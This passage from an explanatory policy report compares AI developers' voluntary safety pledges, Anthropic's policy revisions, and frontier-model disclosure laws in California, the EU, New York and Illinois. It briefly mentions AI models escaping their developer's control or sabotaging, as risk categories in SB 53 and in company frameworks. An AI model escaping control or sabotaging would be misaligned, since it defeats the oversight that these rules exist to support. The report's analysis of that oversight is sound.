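| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the research threshold, on which compulsory outside review depends |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
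| 3.3 | 26 May | Refines the rules for separate analyses of individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires notice of redactions; lets a report describe the position up to 30 days before publication; makes the research threshold harder to cross; guarantees the full report to fewer staff |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Trust. Outsiders have no role in the decision. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

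Critics consider this the most important fact about the policy. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", since the company can change the policy's contents at any time, and called it a plan of action, not a set of commitments. In an earlier post in the same series, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on, but thanked it for saying so openly.

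The defence is that the old policy was never as binding as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity by someone involved in the policy, notes that Anthropic could always revise it. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's researchers also thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

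The debate is mostly about Anthropic's promise to halt dangerous development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it has done so.

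The pledges do little to prevent any of this. Anthropic published a long explanation alongside version 3.0, which kept its Seoul promise to explain changes.

Anthropic's most ambitious step on outside checks is not yet in its policy. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they had started work by November, and described this and other voluntary measures as first steps that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without needing Board approval or recording the decision in a change log.

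## Do disclosure laws now replace the pledges?

The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". By December 2026 that had happened only in part. California and the European Union had binding disclosure rules for the makers of the most powerful models, and those rules are firmer than either pledge on severe risks. But the White House pledge also calls for public reporting on a model's effects on fairness and bias, which neither set of rules requires. The Seoul commitments have no expiry clause, so new laws do not end them.

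### Reading the expiry clause

The White House did not specify whose regulations would count. The most natural candidate is a federal law, because the preamble to the commitments describes them as a step towards binding obligations and includes a promise to pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has not passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

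The closest thing to a federal replacement is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with five cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. That would put much of both pledges into law.

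The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and cosponsor, is rewriting it so that more protective state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

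A company would have a weak case for arguing that state or European rules have ended its White House commitments, because the eight commitments include marking AI-generated content and researching bias, and California's main law on frontier models covers neither. No company appears to have claimed publicly that its 2023 promises have expired.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. A covered developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must disclose more.

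Because the computing-power threshold is fixed, a model above it needs a report even if a rival's model is better, unlike under the July 2023 scope rule. A capable model trained with less computing power needs no report, and more such models will be exempt if developers keep finding ways to train good models with less of it. The Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

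Every developer above the threshold must publish a "transparency report" by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic contents resemble a product label: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise:

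- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow its own framework.

A company can put all this in a system card. The sixth White House commitment explicitly covers only the results of adversarial testing, and it sets no deadline. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose summaries of the results of all catastrophic-risk assessments they conduct on a model under their frameworks by the time they deploy it.

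It also covers more kinds of release. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which the White House wording did not clearly cover, probably counts as deployment, because the chosen organisations were using the model to find flaws in software. Google might have claimed the exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental while it gathered feedback, but it would have struggled to show that evaluation was the primary purpose of a product anyone could use for free.

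SB 53 covers a much narrower range of harms than the White House pledge. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, or one that discriminated against millions of people.

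#### The framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework") and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protection of model weights and risks from models used only by its staff. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes but set no deadline.

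The company still chooses its own thresholds and can raise them. SB 53 mainly prevents it from publishing one policy and following another.

#### What a company may keep back

Companies may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They do not have to weigh secrecy against the public benefit of disclosure, as the Seoul exception clause requires. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

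This notice is less useful than it looks, because large developers only have to publish "summaries" of their risk assessments. A company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything, though it risks a penalty if the summary becomes materially misleading.

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can read about the models a company sells but not, under this provision, about more powerful ones its researchers use. Anthropic's Risk Reports publicly cover some internal models, though SB 53 does not require this.

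#### Penalties

The state attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements may matter more than the size of its fines. The pledges could probably be enforced only through a federal deceptive-practices case, which would have had to rely on vague promises. California's attorney general can now sue a large developer that misleads the public about its handling of catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report violations, which is important because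 outsiders can seldom tell whether a company skipped a test.

### What goes to the regulator in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them start in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

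The main recipient of information is the Commission's AI Office. The Act distributes disclosure among three groups:

| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The AI Office | Technical documentation on request, including how the developer tested the model |
| Businesses that build products on the model | Documentation that explains its capabilities and limitations |
| The public | A summary of the content used to train it |

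The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write a safety framework and, for each covered model, a Model Report explaining how they assessed the risks, what they found, which safeguards they applied and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. These documents are close to what a conscientious company would publish under the Seoul commitment on implementation, but the full versions go to the AI Office.

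The public gets summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may also remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Publication lets independent researchers find mistakes that the company and the regulator have missed. This is a stronger argument than the one a company could make against publication, that the regulator already has the full report.

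Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that do not sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires the same public reports as California's law but sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office that can add publication requirements, so the duties could grow without a new law. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which neither New York nor California does. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent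 auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Seoul signatories promised only to say how, "if at all", outsiders were involved.

### Frameworks written for the law

A company that must comply with its published framework has a reason to write it cautiously and may prefer to keep its voluntary policy in a separate document. Anthropic separated the two in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and could go further than the law.

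Having two documents makes it clearer which promises are legally binding, but readers now have to consult both. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold, while the policy contains the fuller promises about public Risk Reports. A breach of the compliance framework can bring a fine, but a breach of the voluntary policy probably cannot unless the company misleads the public about it.

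An early dispute over SB 53 showed how much a framework's wording matters once it has legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such capabilities came with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. Under the pledges alone, this would have been an argument about good faith, but under SB 53 California's attorney general could take it to court.

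### Did lawmakers use the pledges as a model?

In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily writing, following and publishing safety frameworks, and called this an industry best practice. It said it was acting because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate repeated this finding almost word for word. Legislators in both states therefore started from the companies' own practice and presented the law as a way of making everyone follow it.

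Neither bill mentions the White House commitments or the Seoul summit. It is still plausible that Seoul influenced them, because nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025 came after the summit. By the time California legislated, it could cite an industry practice that the Seoul deadline had helped create.

California might well have required published frameworks without the Seoul commitments, because SB 53 also grew out of an earlier state bill. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models that would have required written safety plans. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February, three months before the Seoul summit. Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee,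 SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and is much narrower than SB 1047, with a focus on transparency.

There is less evidence that California's law drew on the White House reporting pledge. The first White House commitment and the California law both use the term "transparency reports," but the phrase is common. Both the pledge and the law ask for information on intended uses. However, the Legislature left out half of the pledge's list, including limitations and societal risks, two of its main items.

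California's text then became the model for other states, and Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for them in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law largely tracks the other two. The companies' voluntary frameworks therefore shaped law in three states, mostly through SB 53.

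### A worked example: a release in December 2026

Suppose a Californian company with billions of dollars in revenue releases a new model to the public in the United States and Europe on 1 December 2026. The company was one of the first seven White House signatories and has also signed the Seoul pledge and the whole EU Code. The model is the most capable on the market and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. New York's law is not yet in force.

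| | Pledges alone | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks | Public: evaluations conducted, where responsible, and results of adversarial testing | Public: summaries of assessments and results | AI Office: full Model Report. Public: a summary where necessary |
| Limitations | Public, where they affect appropriate use | Nothing specific | Business customers, and the AI Office on request |
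| Fairness and bias | Public discussion | Nothing | No specific public report |
| Training data | Nothing | Nothing, though a separate California law requires documentation | Public summary |
| Outsiders' role | Public explanation, "if at all" | Public: extent of their involvement | AI Office, in the Model Report |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, and the company must comply with it | AI Office: full version. Public: a summary where necessary |
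| Deadline for the model's report | None | By release | Model Report due around release; no fixed public date |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the company published a report that satisfied only SB 53, readers would learn on release day whether it had found a catastrophic risk. They might not learn that the model performs much worse in some languages or gives poorer medical advice to some groups of patients. The White House pledge is the only one of the three that calls for discussing such findings publicly. Business customers in Europe would receive information on the model's limitations, but people using those customers' products might never see it.

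Now suppose the model is second to a rival's in capability. The July 2023 White House pledge no longer calls for a report, and the Seoul definition also excludes the model. California and the EU still require the same disclosures. For a large developer just behind the leader, the laws clearly require more disclosure than the pledges do.

Magic, a smaller signatory, probably earns less than $500 million a year, so SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework even if it trained a model above the threshold. For companies that train smaller models, or that offer nothing in Europe or the three American states, the pledges may be the only disclosure promises they have made to a government. Apple never signed at Seoul, but in the White House text it promised to discuss the societal risks of any model within scope, regardless of the computing power used.

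### The voluntary side since Seoul

Later summits did little to follow up on the Seoul commitments. The closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain did not sign, noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but did not assess which companies had published a framework on time. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share insights from anonymised usage data and to test models in more languages. These are useful subjects for disclosure, but they do not concern severe risks or safety frameworks.

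No company appears to have publicly withdrawn from either pledge. This is limited evidence of commitment, because a company can stop keeping a voluntary promise without announcing it. The Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for frameworks remained on the British government's list. The White House text is now in the archive of Biden's website, and the administration that collected the promises is no longer in office to follow up on them.

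The present administration prefers arrangements that stay out of public view. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. Officials have kept the framework for it private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* after a White House meeting with leading AI companies that August. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies argued in a letter to Trump on 9 September that the framework "must be public". The government may learn more about a model through this process than it would have under the 2023 pledge, but the public does not know the rules.

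#### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
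2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The reports go to the board committee, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could receive a damning audit, fix nothing for months and keep the findings private, although fixing nothing would break its promise to remedy problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so it does not trigger the expiry clause.

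The accord is stronger than either pledge on outside checks because it commits the companies to having an auditor, not just to explaining whether they have one. All six also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to explain what role outsiders play, and that promise would often cover an auditor hired under the accord. Together, the two texts require these companies to use outside reviewers and tell the public about their role, but not to publish the reviewers' findings.

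Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", much as the Biden administration had called its own commitments a first step.
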